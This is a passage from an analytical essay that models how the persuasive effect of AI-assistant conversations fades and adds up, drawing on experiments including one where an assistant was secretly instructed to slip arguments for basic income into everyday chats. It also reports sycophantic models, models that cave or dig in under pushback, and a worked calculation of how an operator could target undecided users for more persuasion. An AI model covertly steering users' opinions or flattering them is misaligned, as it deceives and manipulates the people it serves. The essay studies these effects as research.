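The average shift over the ten months is 5.7 points if the effect fades at a constant rate and just over 3 points on the other two curves. An estimate of a conversation's total influence from the two surveys could therefore be off by a factor of almost two, even if both surveys were perfectly accurate.

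More data do not always show which decay curve is right. Hill and colleagues estimated a half-life of 11 days when they assumed a constant rate of decay and 2 days when they applied a power curve to the same presidential data. They preferred curves that fall quickly and then level off because simpler comparisons of recent and older advertisements showed that pattern, but these curves fitted only slightly better.

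The appendix to the field experiment has the most detailed data on how the effect of conversations with an AI fades. Velez and colleagues asked about social media in seven surveys, the last about nine weeks after the assistant had stopped arguing its side. The appendix puts all the surveys on one scale, which makes the first estimate 0.173 instead of 0.168. Both curves in the table start at 0.173 and pass through the second estimate.

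| Weeks after the first survey | Measured effect | Constant rate | Fast part plus lasting 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.046 |

Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, and both curves pass within that distance of every estimate. The curves separate clearly only later. After ten months, the remaining effect would be practically zero under the constant rate and 0.026 standard deviations under the other curve. The researchers would have needed about twenty times as many participants to detect an effect that small reliably. Producing a larger initial effect would be an easier way to tell the curves apart.

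For one of the five questions in those surveys, the effect does seem to have a part that fades quickly and a part that lasts. The persuasive assistant reduced agreement that scientists consider social media harmful by 0.19 standard deviations at first and 0.08 three weeks later. The effect then stayed between 0.09 and 0.11 for another five weeks. But with five questions, one could show this pattern by chance, and by the last survey the effect was down to 0.07 and no longer clearly different from zero.

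### Forgetting, or hearing the other side

A low retention rate may mean that people forgot the argument, or that they remember it but have since heard a better one.

Written arguments can change readers' opinions for weeks without a conversation, an AI or any further intervention by researchers. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that reading newspaper opinion pieces shifted people's views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the shifts lasted at least a month.

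*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) surveyed Americans in four rounds, with 2,898 people in the last, and randomised which articles about climate change they saw. Science coverage made people's beliefs more accurate, but Ethan Porter, one of the researchers, calls those gains "fleeting" in GW Today's *Study: Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*. Reading articles afterwards that cast doubt on climate science nearly eliminated the gains.

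In the adapted model, sceptical articles belong in the term for outside information, e(t). If a follow-up survey does not record what people read or heard in the meantime, the estimate of φ will include the effect of opposing arguments and be too low. Supportive coverage would make it too high. If every newspaper praised electric cars for a month after Nadia's conversation, her rating might not fall at all, even if she had forgotten everything the assistant told her. A control group removes this problem only if the news affects both groups equally. It may not, because people the assistant has already persuaded have less to learn from supportive news, and their ratings have further to fall when they read criticism. A retention rate estimated on a quiet policy issue may therefore be too high for an election campaign, when opponents are answering every argument.

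## Whether repeated exposures add up

The basic adstock model assumes that each new exposure adds its full effect to whatever remains of the earlier ones. Follow-up surveys after a single conversation cannot test this assumption. The best evidence on repeated exposure to an AI assistant comes from an eight-week field experiment on universal basic income by Velez and colleagues.

### The eight-week field experiment

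Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 people enrolled, and 3,160 of the active users entered the main experiment in August 2026. By then they had used the assistant for four weeks, and their average trust in it had risen slightly.

The researchers randomly divided these people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the person's earlier view of basic income. Another 1,106 used the same assistant without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. Everyone could earn $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

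Under the hidden instructions, the assistant was to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, and to add one or two sentences in its favor. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and to leave the subject alone if no opening came up. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in everyday conversations about money and work.

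Even so, the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had not encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and, a week later, suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end of the study, 40% of the group still had not encountered the subject.

Eight weeks of this moved attitudes towards the assistant's side by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. Seven weekly surveys, which included one of the final survey's three questions about basic income, showed no clear effect in any week and no upward trend.

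The 0.034 is an average that includes people who never encountered the argument, which dilutes the effect. Assignment to the treatment group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the researchers divided 0.034 by 0.51 to estimate the effect on those who did encounter the argument. The result was 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the overt effect. Most of these people had encountered the argument more than once. People in the treatment group with at least one such conversation had 2.7 on average.

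The assistant's models could persuade people about basic income. In a separate test with 1,000 online participants, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, its more advanced option.

### What adstock predicts

If every mention had as much effect as the overt conversation, an adstock model would predict a far larger effect than the experiment found. The same researchers' social media experiment suggests a half-life of about four weeks, or a weekly retention rate of 0.84. At that rate, a mention at a random time in the eight weeks would retain, on average, 54% of its effect at the end. Because the model is linear, the average number of mentions is enough to predict the average effect, even though many people had none.

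| What counts as a touch | Touches per person | Adstock at the end | Predicted effect at 0.36 per touch | Predicted ÷ measured | β that fits the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of basic income | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 13 | 0.03 |
| A conversation that argued the assigned side | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 7 | 0.05 |

The second row is the fairer test, since a mention that makes no argument is unlikely to persuade anyone. The predicted effect in that row is still seven times the measured one. A longer half-life widens the gap. With the 3.6 months implied by the ten-month follow-up of Hackenburg and colleagues, the prediction is eleven times the measured effect.

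The timing of the mentions doesn't help explain the result either. Exposure was concentrated in the last three weeks, after the researchers changed the platform, so less of the effect should have faded by the final survey. If half of the argued conversations took place in those weeks, the adstock would be 0.71 instead of 0.66, and the prediction would be 0.26 standard deviations.

So either a brief mention is much weaker than an overt conversation, or its effect fades much faster. On the stricter count, a half-life of three days would reconcile the full effect of 0.36 per exposure with the measured 0.034. One result seems to support faster fading. The effect was 0.099 among the 24% of respondents who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last week.

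I would not read much into that pattern, though.

Only about 11% of openings led to a mention, so few of the people with a recent opening had encountered a recent argument. If one in nine had, each mention would need an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations to account for the larger effect, well above the overt conversation's 0.36. The participants' own use of the assistant, rather than random assignment, also determined which group they were in. The effect in the social media experiment faded far more slowly than a three-day half-life implies, although participants in that experiment had been paid to discuss the subject, which may have prolonged the effect.

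The more likely explanation is that the mentions were weak, and much of that weakness may come from how short they were. Stealth conversations contained about a quarter as many words on basic income as the overt one. If the effect were proportional to that word count, each stealth conversation would have an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adstock would then predict a total of 0.06, which is inside the confidence interval. The result is therefore compatible with exposures adding up, as long as β depends on the dose.

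Inattention may be part of the explanation, along with length. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people who only read a 200-word message changed their views about two-thirds as much as people who had a full conversation, so short text can persuade without a conversation. But those participants were reading only about the policy. Someone who has asked for help with a household budget is probably thinking about the budget and may skim a remark about basic income.

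A β of about 0.05 standard deviations per argued conversation is therefore a better starting point than 0.36 for an adstock of stealth mentions. The confidence interval includes values from zero to about 0.1.

### Did more mentions move people further?

Two of the experiment's results bear more directly on accumulation, and both look like evidence against it. The effect did not grow from week to week, and it was no larger among people whose conversations offered more openings.

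The weekly surveys could not have detected slow growth. If each argued conversation is worth 0.05, the effect should climb from zero to about 0.03 over eight weeks, but each weekly estimate had a standard error of nearly 0.02. The surveys do provide evidence against mentions having a strong effect. If each mention were worth 0.36, the effect would have passed 0.14 by the fifth week, even with half of the arguments still to come.

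To predict who would have more openings, Velez and colleagues replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks through the persuasive assistant and recorded how often it raised basic income. These conversations came before the treatment, so it could not have affected the prediction. The third of people with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 argued conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. But the estimated effect was no larger for people with more predicted openings.

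If each conversation has an effect of 0.05, adstock predicts a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations between those two thirds. The published interval, converted to the same comparison, is roughly −0.10 to 0.08. This excludes 0.21, the difference expected if the mentions were as strong as the overt conversation, but the interval is too wide to show whether weak mentions add up or the second one has no effect.

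A comparison the researchers made after seeing the data gives weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. It was easier for the assistant to argue for a basic income than against it, so people who received the favourable arguments had 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for the others. The effect was 0.057 in the first group and 0.022 in the second. The additional mentions may have contributed to the larger effect, but the arguments against a basic income were also more hedged.

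### One dose of partisan news or two

A cleaner test would randomly assign some people to one exposure and others to two. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried this with partisan news in *Dynamic Persuasion*. In November 2017 they had Americans read either a short article for or against legalising marijuana, in the style of MSNBC or Fox News, or an article about grocery shopping. Participants read another article a week later and answered a final survey a week after that. The first round had 7,385 participants and the last had 4,501.

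The Fox article moved attitudes by 0.13 standard deviations at first and 0.21 two weeks later, while the MSNBC article had no clear effect. These estimates come from people who chose their own second article, which could have reinforced or offset the first. In 2021 the researchers therefore ran two more experiments with a single exposure, this time about breaking up large technology companies. After watching an MSNBC clip, people wanted to break up 0.49 more companies than those who had watched a cooking clip, and 0.23 more a week later. Some other effects were no longer distinguishable from zero by then. Together, the experiments show that a short article or clip can affect attitudes for at least a week.

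The evidence on accumulation is much thinner. In the marijuana experiment, 1,192 people had both of their articles assigned at random, but they were split across nine combinations of at most 148 people each. Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign that two partisan articles had more effect than one. Their estimates were so imprecise that they could hardly have detected a difference, since the confidence interval for two Fox articles ran from about −5 to nearly 6 times the effect of a single article.

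They then calculated that, even if the second article worked as well as the first, a study comparing just three combinations would need 12,146 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the effect of two Fox articles from that of one. Repeating the original nine combinations would take 36,439 people. If the second article had a weaker effect, which they consider more plausible, the study would need even more. They conclude that experiments of this kind are beyond most researchers' budgets unless an analyst adds strong assumptions about how effects accumulate, and adstock is one such assumption.

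That conclusion depends on how small the articles' effect was. An overt conversation with an AI shifts people's attitudes almost three times as much as the articles did, and Velez and colleagues also made their estimates more precise by adjusting for attitudes they had measured several times beforehand. At the precision of their overt comparison, about 750 people would be enough to detect a second conversation that added 0.1 standard deviations, a little over a quarter of the first one's effect. Half would have two conversations and half only the later one.

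*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design but lacks a comparison group that had only one conversation. In its dataset, 770 Italian adults each talked with an AI once a week for four weeks, always about the same subject: climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each session, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Someone who answered 30 out of 100 every week might have changed their opinion four times, or might have reported the same change four times. The models also had no assigned side to argue, only an instruction to point out fallacies in what the user wrote.

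### When repetition stops working

Advertising researchers have long had reason to doubt that the effects of repeated exposures simply add up, because a message can lose its effect when people have encountered it too often. Researchers call this wear-out.

In an experiment by Cacioppo and Petty (1979), 193 students listened to a recorded argument for more university funding one, three or five times. *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary of the study, reports that agreement was highest after a moderate number of hearings and then declined. The unfavourable thoughts that students wrote down became rarer at first and then more common, possibly because the extra hearings initially helped them appreciate the argument and later bored or irritated them. The number of arguments a student could recall had almost no correlation with how much their attitude changed.

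Adstock cannot reproduce that decline with a positive β, because each additional exposure raises the total. A saturation curve can flatten the rise but not reverse it. However, the students heard the same recording repeatedly through headphones, which is much more concentrated exposure than an assistant's remarks over several weeks.

Claypool et al. describe experiments by Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001) in which people analysed a repeated message less carefully than a new one. If so, repetition might help a weak argument because people would scrutinise it less. *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* reports on nearly two weeks of daily advertisements against distracted driving. The advertisements made people think more about the message and provoked reactance, a resistance to feeling pushed, but did not change attitudes. Anger rose steadily with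 each exposure, while the other reactions showed no trend.

Naik, Mantrala and Sawyer (1998), in *Planning Media Schedules in the Presence of Dynamic Advertising Quality*, added wear-out to the goodwill model of Nerlove and Arrow. In their model, an advertisement becomes less effective when people encounter it too often, and also as it ages, however rarely it runs. During a pause, people forget the details and effectiveness recovers. An advertiser can therefore do better by running bursts with gaps between them than by spending the same amount every week.

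Diminishing effects can make the running total much smaller. If each of Nadia's six weekly conversations about electric cars is 30% less effective than the one before, and the retention rate is 0.8, she ends week six 11.6 points above her starting point, instead of 29.5 points if all six were as effective as the first.

Naik and colleagues tested their model, which includes wear-out, on awareness data for a cereal and a milk chocolate. It fitted better than four other well-known advertising models, but not decisively better than plain Nerlove–Arrow, which has no wear-out. The data therefore gave little reason to include wear-out, though brand totals may be too coarse to show it.

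Wear-out probably doesn't explain the small effect in the basic-income experiment, because the people who encountered the argument did so fewer than three times on average over two months. An assistant can also vary its wording and fit its case to the question, which should slow wear-out, though no experiment here has tested that. Someone who asks about cars every day might tire of the answer much sooner.

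### Spacing

The time between exposures may matter as well as their number. Sahni (2011), in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures*, studied this with 11 field experiments on one of India's largest restaurant search sites. The experiments randomized whether each user session could include banner advertisements for a particular restaurant and, within those sessions, which pages displayed the banner. The data covered 211,135 users over about twelve weeks in 2010.

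Within a session, the banners raised the share of people who looked up the restaurant's phone number from 0.23% to 0.34%. Their effects also carried over to later sessions but did not fully add up. Sahni estimates that five banners in a second session raised the chance of a visit to the restaurant's page by 1.5 percentage points for people who had seen none in the first session, but by only 0.5 points for those who had seen five. This is the most direct evidence here that earlier exposures can reduce the effect of later ones.

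Spacing seemed to reduce the loss. Among people who saw at least three banners in their second session, 2.5% visited the restaurant's page in their third session if their first two sessions were within a week of each other, compared with 4.4% if the gap was longer. People chose when to return, so frequent visitors may have differed from the rest in other ways. The same pattern appeared in a regression that accounted for the number of banners and the gaps between sessions, but it was clear only when the first two sessions were no more than 15 days apart.

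Plain adstock predicts the opposite. Moving an earlier touch further into the past while the last one stays in place can only lower the total. If a saturation curve is applied before adstock, spreading touches from the same week across different weeks could increase the total, but widening the gap between touches already in different weeks would not.

Sahni proposed a model from memory research instead. Leaving out a constant for each person, the strength of a memory is:

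M = a₁^(−d₁) + a₂^(−d₂) + …

Here a_k is the time since touch k, and d_k is how fast the effect of that touch fades. Each touch has its own rate:

d_k = b + cM_k

M_k is the strength of the memory just before touch k. A touch fades more slowly when it arrives after a long gap than when the memory is still fresh. The log-odds of a purchase rise with the logarithm of the memory strength M.

The table applies this to two conversations. The second always takes place 30 days before Nadia chooses a car, and only the gap between the two conversations varies. The values b = 0.3 and c = 0.5 are invented, and time is measured in days. The adstock column uses a weekly retention rate of 0.8.

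| Gap between conversations | Left of the first | Left of the second | Memory strength | Adstock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 14 days | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 180 days | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The two totals are on different scales, so only the direction of change is comparable. As the gap between conversations widens, adstock falls, while memory strength rises and then falls because the second conversation gains from a longer gap but the first keeps fading. The gain disappears if c is zero. Sahni tested a Nerlove–Arrow model against data and rejected it in favour of the memory model, which also better predicted the behaviour of people who saw advertisements in quick succession.

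It is doubtful that this carries over to arguments. A banner for a restaurant works if the name comes to mind when someone is hungry, so better recall should mean more visits. The students in Cacioppo and Petty's study changed their opinions without remembering more of the arguments. Spacing might therefore matter more when an assistant recommends a brand of car than when it argues for a basic income.

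### What a more forceful assistant could do

Velez and colleagues list features of their study that could have made the effect larger or smaller than it would be in practice. They chose a policy on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to keep chatting and added features that encouraged economic conversations, all of which probably made stealth persuasion easier. But their instructions were deliberately mild, and they had not trained the models to be more persuasive. Participants had also known the assistant for only four weeks before the treatment, and the consent form warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. The effect was small enough that the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so how long it lasted is unknown.

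A determined company could do more by training a model to find better openings, draw on slanted sources or argue at greater length, or by having it raise the subject more often. If the assistant had argued its side in all of the roughly 18 conversations per person that offered an opening, at 0.05 standard deviations each and with a four-week half-life, an adstock model would predict a total effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, more than the overt conversation produced. If each new argument only restored the effect of the previous one, the total would stay at about 0.05. The field experiment cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth, so it leaves open whether repeating the argument would persuade people more than making it once.

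More frequent arguments would also be easier to notice. Even the mild version left users 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using the assistant, and a user who leaves receives no further touches. When the researchers replayed 437 opening messages with openly persuasive instructions, a model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of cases. These scores are only a proxy for what real users would do, but they suggest that raising β or the number of touches also affects whether people come back.

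## Why an assistant's user is not a passive audience

A television viewer cannot choose when a car advertisement runs or argue with it, and everyone watching sees the same one. Carryover models were built for that kind of exposure, so they take the list of exposures as given. An assistant's user partly determines her own exposures. Nadia decides when to bring up electric cars and what to ask, and if she objects to an answer, her objection changes the next one. The assistant may remember what she said last month. Her opinion of the assistant affects how much its answers influence her, and she can stop using it if it annoys her.

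Some of these differences only change the value of a parameter. If trust makes people easier to persuade, β can vary with trust, as it does in the adapted model. Users' control over the touches causes a deeper problem, because their propensity then helps determine the touches, which in turn determine their propensity.

### When propensity brings on more touches

Let s(t) be how far Nadia's propensity is above her baseline at the start of week t, and m(t) the number of conversations that week in which the assistant argues for an electric car. A share φ of her shift survives each week, and each conversation adds β:

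s(t+1) = φs(t) + βm(t)

Now let the number of conversations depend on how far she has already moved:

m(t) = m0 + κs(t)

Here m0 is the number of conversations she would have at her baseline, and κ (kappa) is the strength of the feedback, the effect of her current state on the touches she receives next. Put the second equation into the first:

s(t+1) = (φ + βκ)s(t) + βm0

This is the adstock rule with φ + βκ in place of φ. Part of what looks like a lasting effect of old conversations is the effect of new ones that they led to. Propensity stops changing when s(t+1) = s(t), which gives the long-run level:

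s* = βm0 / (1 − φ − βκ)

Suppose φ is 0.8 and β is 0.1, on a scale where 1 equals 100 rating points. Each conversation then adds 10 points, as Nadia's first one did. Let m0 be 0.25, or one conversation every four weeks.

| κ | Effective retention rate | Half-life | Long-run rise | Conversations in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.6 | 1.4 weeks | 6.25 points | One every eight weeks |
| 0 | 0.8 | 3.1 weeks | 12.5 points | One every four weeks |
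| 1.5 | 0.95 | 13.5 weeks | 50 points | One a week |
| 2 | 1 | None | No limit | More every week |

A κ of 1.5 is fairly weak feedback. For every 10 points Nadia has moved, she has about one extra conversation every seven weeks. Yet this feedback makes the long-run rise four times as large. A negative κ is just as plausible, since someone who has made up her mind, or bought the car, has less reason to ask.

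When the effective rate reaches 1, new conversations replace exactly what fades, so Nadia gains another 2.5 points every week. Above 1, the weekly gains themselves grow. Neither can continue for long on a scale that ends at 100, so saturation matters here. Suppose m conversations in a week add 20m/(m+2) points. When conversations are rare, each still adds about 10 points, but no week can add more than 20. With a κ of 3, the linear model grows without limit, but this one levels off at 44 points above the baseline, with about 1.6 conversations a week.

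An S-shaped curve can produce two stable levels. If m conversations add 20m²/(m²+2.25) points and κ is 2.5, Nadia can settle either 10 or 50 points above her baseline. She moves toward 10 if she starts below 20, and toward 50 if she starts above it. A short burst of persuasion that carried her past 20 would have a permanent effect, even at an ordinary φ of 0.8. Nobody has shown that conversations work this way, but if they did, the effect could not be detected with a model that has a fixed retention rate.

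Near 1, small errors in κ also matter a great deal. Raising κ from 1.5 to 1.8 increases the long-run rise from 50 points to 125, which is impossible. Strong feedback also takes a long time to show, so a month-long study could easily miss feedback that eventually quadruples an assistant's influence. Starting from her baseline, Nadia would be 9.3 points up after four weeks with a κ of 1.5, and 7.4 points up with no feedback. After ten weeks, she would be 20 points up with feedback and 11 without.

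### Do conversations lead to more conversations?

The most direct evidence concerns emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Of those who had talked with the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a stranger.

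Most of the gap comes from the people who met a stranger, so this is weaker evidence of positive feedback than it looks. According to the published counts, 68% of the AI group had preferred an AI from the start, so that share hardly changed. Among the people who met a stranger, the share preferring an AI fell from 62% to 45.5%, perhaps because the strangers were less judgmental than people had expected.

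A longer experiment by the same researchers and OpenAI is better evidence. For 28 days, 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, after being randomly assigned to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those with personal topics, and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those free to talk about anything. It stayed at about 20% among those with impersonal topics, such as work or recipes. So the feedback seems to depend on the subject of the conversations.

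These are statements about what people would do. The instructions fixed how often participants talked, so the experiment could not measure whether they would have chosen to come back more often. Many of the 2,539 people who started also dropped out or skipped too many sessions, probably including those who enjoyed the conversations least.

People seem to return to an assistant partly because it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than other participants to say that it understood them best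 and was easiest to talk to.

This makes it harder to use an assistant to change people's minds, because doing so usually requires disagreeing with them. The stealth assistant in the eight-week experiment on basic income left users a little less willing to continue, even though it argued rarely and briefly. In the model, this kind of annoyance lowers m.

*Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) found no feedback between use and trust, but its design made feedback hard to detect. The study invited people in the Netherlands to get a recipe from a virtual assistant on each of 15 weekdays. Among the 242 people analysed, greater use did not predict higher trust later, nor did greater trust predict more use later. But participants earned a bonus for completing at least 80% of the sessions and averaged about 4.7 out of a possible 5 a week, which left little variation in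 use to explain. Paying people to talk to an assistant on a schedule helps measure β and φ because it keeps propensity from affecting the touches, but this also makes κ hard to estimate.

### Answering back

People who argue against a message come up with reasons for the view they already hold, which makes them harder to persuade. They seem to do this less with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model tried to talk people out of an opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and told the others that the model was another participant. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

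In pilot studies, people rated AI as less open to persuasion than humans, and many described its positions as fixed in advance, so arguing with it may have seemed pointless. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, the participants argued more and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank. Tomaino reports that the same happened when participants aimed to persuade their partner. The advantage also disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer.

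If this explanation is right, β depends partly on a belief about machines that experience could change. Users who push back often find that an assistant gives way. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports tests of seven language models in which a user kept repeating the same false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the statement, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it. Pushing back can also have the opposite effect. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case, and the model defended its original answer more strongly the harder they challenged it.

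A user's objections can therefore reverse the direction of a touch or increase its dose. This can bias estimates of the effect of dose from transcripts. If Nadia keeps objecting, the assistant may give her 30 arguments for an electric car, while a friend who agrees at once hears five. The largest doses would then go to the people who were hardest to persuade, and extra arguments would look useless or even harmful. Randomly assigning people to an assistant does not remove this bias, because their objections still affect how many arguments they hear.

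How users respond can also change over time. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants discussed some items with an AI that argued for the correct answer. In a keyword count, expressions of agreement with the AI, such as "that makes sense", rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last, while signs of independent thinking stayed around 7%. Questions to the AI also rose, from 12.8% to 17.7% by the second session, then slipped to 15.6% in the third.

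The study had no control group, so the cause of these changes is hard to determine. Participants may have trusted the AI more or just wanted to finish. Their accuracy on new items straight after the AI's help was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. This pattern looks more like fatigue or short-term reliance than a lasting loss of skill.

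Participants also changed in different directions. From their written comments, Rani and colleagues classified 14 people as growing dependent on the AI and eight as growing more sceptical of it. The counts are rough, since the paper quotes one participant as an example of both groups. Still, a model with one β for everyone could not capture any such split.

### An assistant that remembers

The five-day experiment in *Tailored to you* found little sign that memory makes an assistant more persuasive by helping it choose arguments that fit the user. Participants talked about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day with one of three versions of a model. One had no information about them, one received summaries of their earlier conversations, and one received a summary of a long survey they had filled in beforehand. How close participants felt to the model, and how useful and competent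 they found it, rose by about the same amount in all three groups.

After the first session, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take the model's advice than people whose model was not personalised, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The version with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so knowledge of the user cannot explain its part of the gap. Its instructions to personalise may have made it sound presumptuous. People in every group then became more willing to take advice, and this rise was fastest among those whose model had the survey summary.

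Memory did seem to affect how much people revealed. The number of personal disclosures in a conversation grew by about 0.16 a session without personalisation and 0.25 with memory. This result was exploratory, but it suggests a slower feedback loop, in which people disclose more to a model with memory and so give it more information to use later. Five days is too short to show whether that eventually makes the model's advice more persuasive.

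An assistant's memory can also cause one conversation about a topic to lead to another, even if the first had no effect on the user's opinion. For example, if an assistant remembers that Nadia once asked about electric cars, it may mention them when she plans a holiday.

### Trust and the next touch

The adapted model assumes that trust makes each touch more effective, but the evidence for this so far only compares different people. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the assumption by having 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT over three rounds. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had read a short warning that it was biased against their side than when they had read a neutral message. The experiment assigned the messages at random, so the warning must have caused the difference. It may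 have worked by lowering trust, or by prompting people to argue back.

It is less clear that trust grows with use. In the recipe study, average trust was 4.76 on a seven-point scale after one week, 4.74 after two and 4.81 after three. The assistant recommended a brand of lemonade once a week, and people's liking for the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.91. When people trusted the assistant more than usual in the second week, they liked the brand more in the third. There was no such link between the first week and the second, or between trust and the intention to buy. Everyone in the study received the recommendations, so some of the increase in liking may have come from seeing the brand's name in three questionnaires.

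The same data suggest that the earlier value of 0.98 a week for ρ, the retention rate of trust, may be too high. Ischen and colleagues separated each person's usual level of trust from temporary departures from it, and estimated that about half of a departure (0.45 and 0.57) remained a week later. Noise in the ratings makes such estimates too low, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, people may have a fairly stable level of trust in an assistant and return to it quickly after a good or bad experience. If so, a company could not easily build up trust over months and then use it for one large attempt at persuasion.

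### Closer, but not necessarily convinced

People can become more attached to an assistant without believing more of what it argues. In the largest study of sycophancy, for example, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, or had no AI to talk to. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's willingness to seek advice from the AI and from close friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This effect appeared early and persisted without growing.

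Participants felt increasingly understood from session to session, even though the researchers reset the chat history each time. The sycophantic group was less satisfied with real-life social contact, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups in how certain people were of their own perspectives or how humble they were about their opinions.

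*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants' conviction in their initial arguments also stayed fairly stable over the Talk2AI experiment's four weekly conversations with an AI. The models had no side to argue, so this is weak evidence of what a determined persuader could do.

A carryover model should include time spent with an assistant, and affection for it, in the equation for how often touches occur, and perhaps in the equation for trust, but should not treat either as a measure of propensity. Someone who talks with an assistant every evening may agree with it about electric cars no more than someone who opened it once. Closeness can still have a large effect in the long run, because it gives the assistant more opportunities to persuade.

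A laboratory experiment on a much simpler judgment did find a gradual change in what people thought. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the first 50 participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers exaggerated the bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time.

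New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. After each judgment, they learned the AI's answer and could change their own. In their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, they picked "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. People who received other humans' answers developed no such bias. When the researchers told participants that the AI was a human, the bias still grew, but by less.

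The experiment is good evidence that many small touches in the same direction can add up. It does not measure κ, because the AI gave its answers regardless of what the participant thought. In the experiment's loop, one group's bias enters the AI, which passes a larger bias on to a different group. If developers train assistants on their users' conversations, opinions could spread in a similar way, which would raise m0 for everyone. But the drift may be much slower for political or moral views, because people have little reason to defend an opinion about the mood of 12 faces, and all 300 trials were part of one experiment.

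### Choosing when to press

The company that runs the assistant can create feedback too, not just the user, by using its estimate of a person's propensity to decide when the assistant argues. Marketing models such as the Dynamic Propensity Model, which helps an insurer decide whom to contact, are built for this kind of targeting. An operator could target conversations the same way to get users to accept a product or a political view.

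The logistic curve shows what the operator stands to gain. Suppose 100 users have a 5% chance of accepting a proposal, 100 have a 50% chance and 100 have a 95% chance, and one touch adds 1 to a person's propensity.

| Chance of accepting before the touch | After the touch | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 points |

If the operator spreads 100 touches at random, about 11 more people accept, compared with about 23 more if all 100 go to the undecided users. Targeting roughly doubles the effect without better arguments, and the other 200 users have no reason to complain of being pushed.

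Timing could matter as much as the choice of person. The insurer's customers revealed little about themselves on most days, whereas an assistant's users may describe their situation outright. Nadia might mention that her car has just failed its inspection, that she has some savings, and that she is tired of thinking about it, so the operator would hardly need to infer her propensity. The experiment on personalisation also found that people tend to reveal more as sessions go on.

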